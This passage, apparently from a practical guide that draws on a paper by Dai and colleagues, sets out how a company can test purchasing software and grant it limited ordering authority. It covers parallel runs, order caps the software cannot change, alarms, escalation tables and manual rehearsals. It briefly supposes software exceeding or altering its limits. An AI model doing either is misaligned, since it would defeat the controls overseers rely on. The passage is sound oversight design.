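An organisation should first run the software in parallel, recording what it would order while a planner places the real orders. The comparison has to track the stock that the software's own orders would have left. For example, software that orders 1,500 boxes a week when 1,600 are needed would fall 1,300 boxes behind over 13 weeks. If each week's comparison started from the real stock, which the planner keeps refilling, it would never show a shortfall of more than 100 boxes.

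A parallel run will probably miss the rare failures, so the company should also test the software on invented or historical emergencies, such as a lost delivery or a typing error that turns 1,600 boxes into 16,000. Dai and colleagues recommend searching for the conditions that would hurt a particular decision rule most. In their formulation, the designer chooses the rule that will

minimise the highest expected cost across all plausible conditions

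Suppose storing a box costs $0.02 a week, so a reserve of 400 boxes costs $8 a week and a reserve of 1,600 costs $32. If past data contain no late deliveries, the smaller reserve looks $24 a week cheaper. But if a delivery arrives a week late, the smaller reserve will leave the plants 1,200 boxes short. If each unit they can't pack costs the company at least $18, the shortage will cost at least $21,600. Even one late delivery in 500 weeks would add an average of at least $43.20 a week to the cost of the smaller reserve, so the larger one is better. Somebody still has to decide which conditions are plausible, because preparing for every imaginable disaster would require too many boxes.

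If the tests go well, the company can grant the software narrow authority. It might let the software place orders of 1,200 to 2,000 boxes with one supplier and send every other order to a planner. The company also needs to cap the total on order, at say 4,000 boxes, because ten orders of 2,000 would each pass the first limit. An alarm should sound when stock runs low, because neither limit would help if the software stopped ordering, which could halt both plants.

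These limits belong in the purchasing system, where the software can't change them. Telling a language model to stay within them is not enough because, as Dai and colleagues point out, such instructions are not enforceable constraints. A purchasing system set to reject any order above 2,000 boxes will reject it whatever instructions the software was given.

Before the software places its first order, the company should also write down what would reduce its authority. Dai and colleagues would expand autonomy only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person responsible. For the boxes, these might be:

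| Signal | Automatic action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An order outside the limits | The purchasing system blocks it | Planner on duty |
| Fewer than 1,000 boxes in stock | Orders return to a fixed 1,600 a week | Planner on duty, who also rebuilds the reserve |
| Orders vary over twice as much as box use for eight weeks | The range narrows to 1,500 to 1,700 | Supply manager |
| A second return to fixed orders within 13 weeks | Every order needs approval | Head of supply planning |

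If the stock alarm sounded at 1,500 boxes, it would catch problems earlier, but it would also go off after every slightly late lorry, and planners would learn to ignore it. The company should record each alarm, what caused it and what happened next, then adjust the thresholds. *Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper, so it offers a sensible design for such rules but no evidence of how much they save.

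Widening the software's authority should take longer than withdrawing it, because one empty warehouse is a good reason to bring approval back, but one good week is little evidence that the software can handle more. After six months without a serious alarm, and with costs no higher than the planner's, the company might let the software order tape and pallets as well. The company should change one setting at a time so that it can tell which change caused a problem. A good record with boxes is weak evidence about transfers between depots, which need their own parallel run. The authority should also lapse on a fixed date, and whenever the software's supplier replaces the model, until somebody has repeated the tests.

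The planner can keep placing the order in one randomly chosen week out of eight, without seeing the software's figure first. This has little downside, keeps the planner in practice and lets the company continue to compare the planner's orders with the software's.

Twice a year, planners should also produce a full weekly plan with the optimiser switched off. They can use a copy of current data, so that a poor plan does no damage, and compare their plan with the optimiser's. A planner who gives North 1,000 units has lost track of what the plant can really make. The rehearsal should include stopping the automatic orders and sending one by hand, since the only person with the right password may have left the company. The first rehearsal should take place before the software is given any authority, while the people who used to place the orders still remember how.
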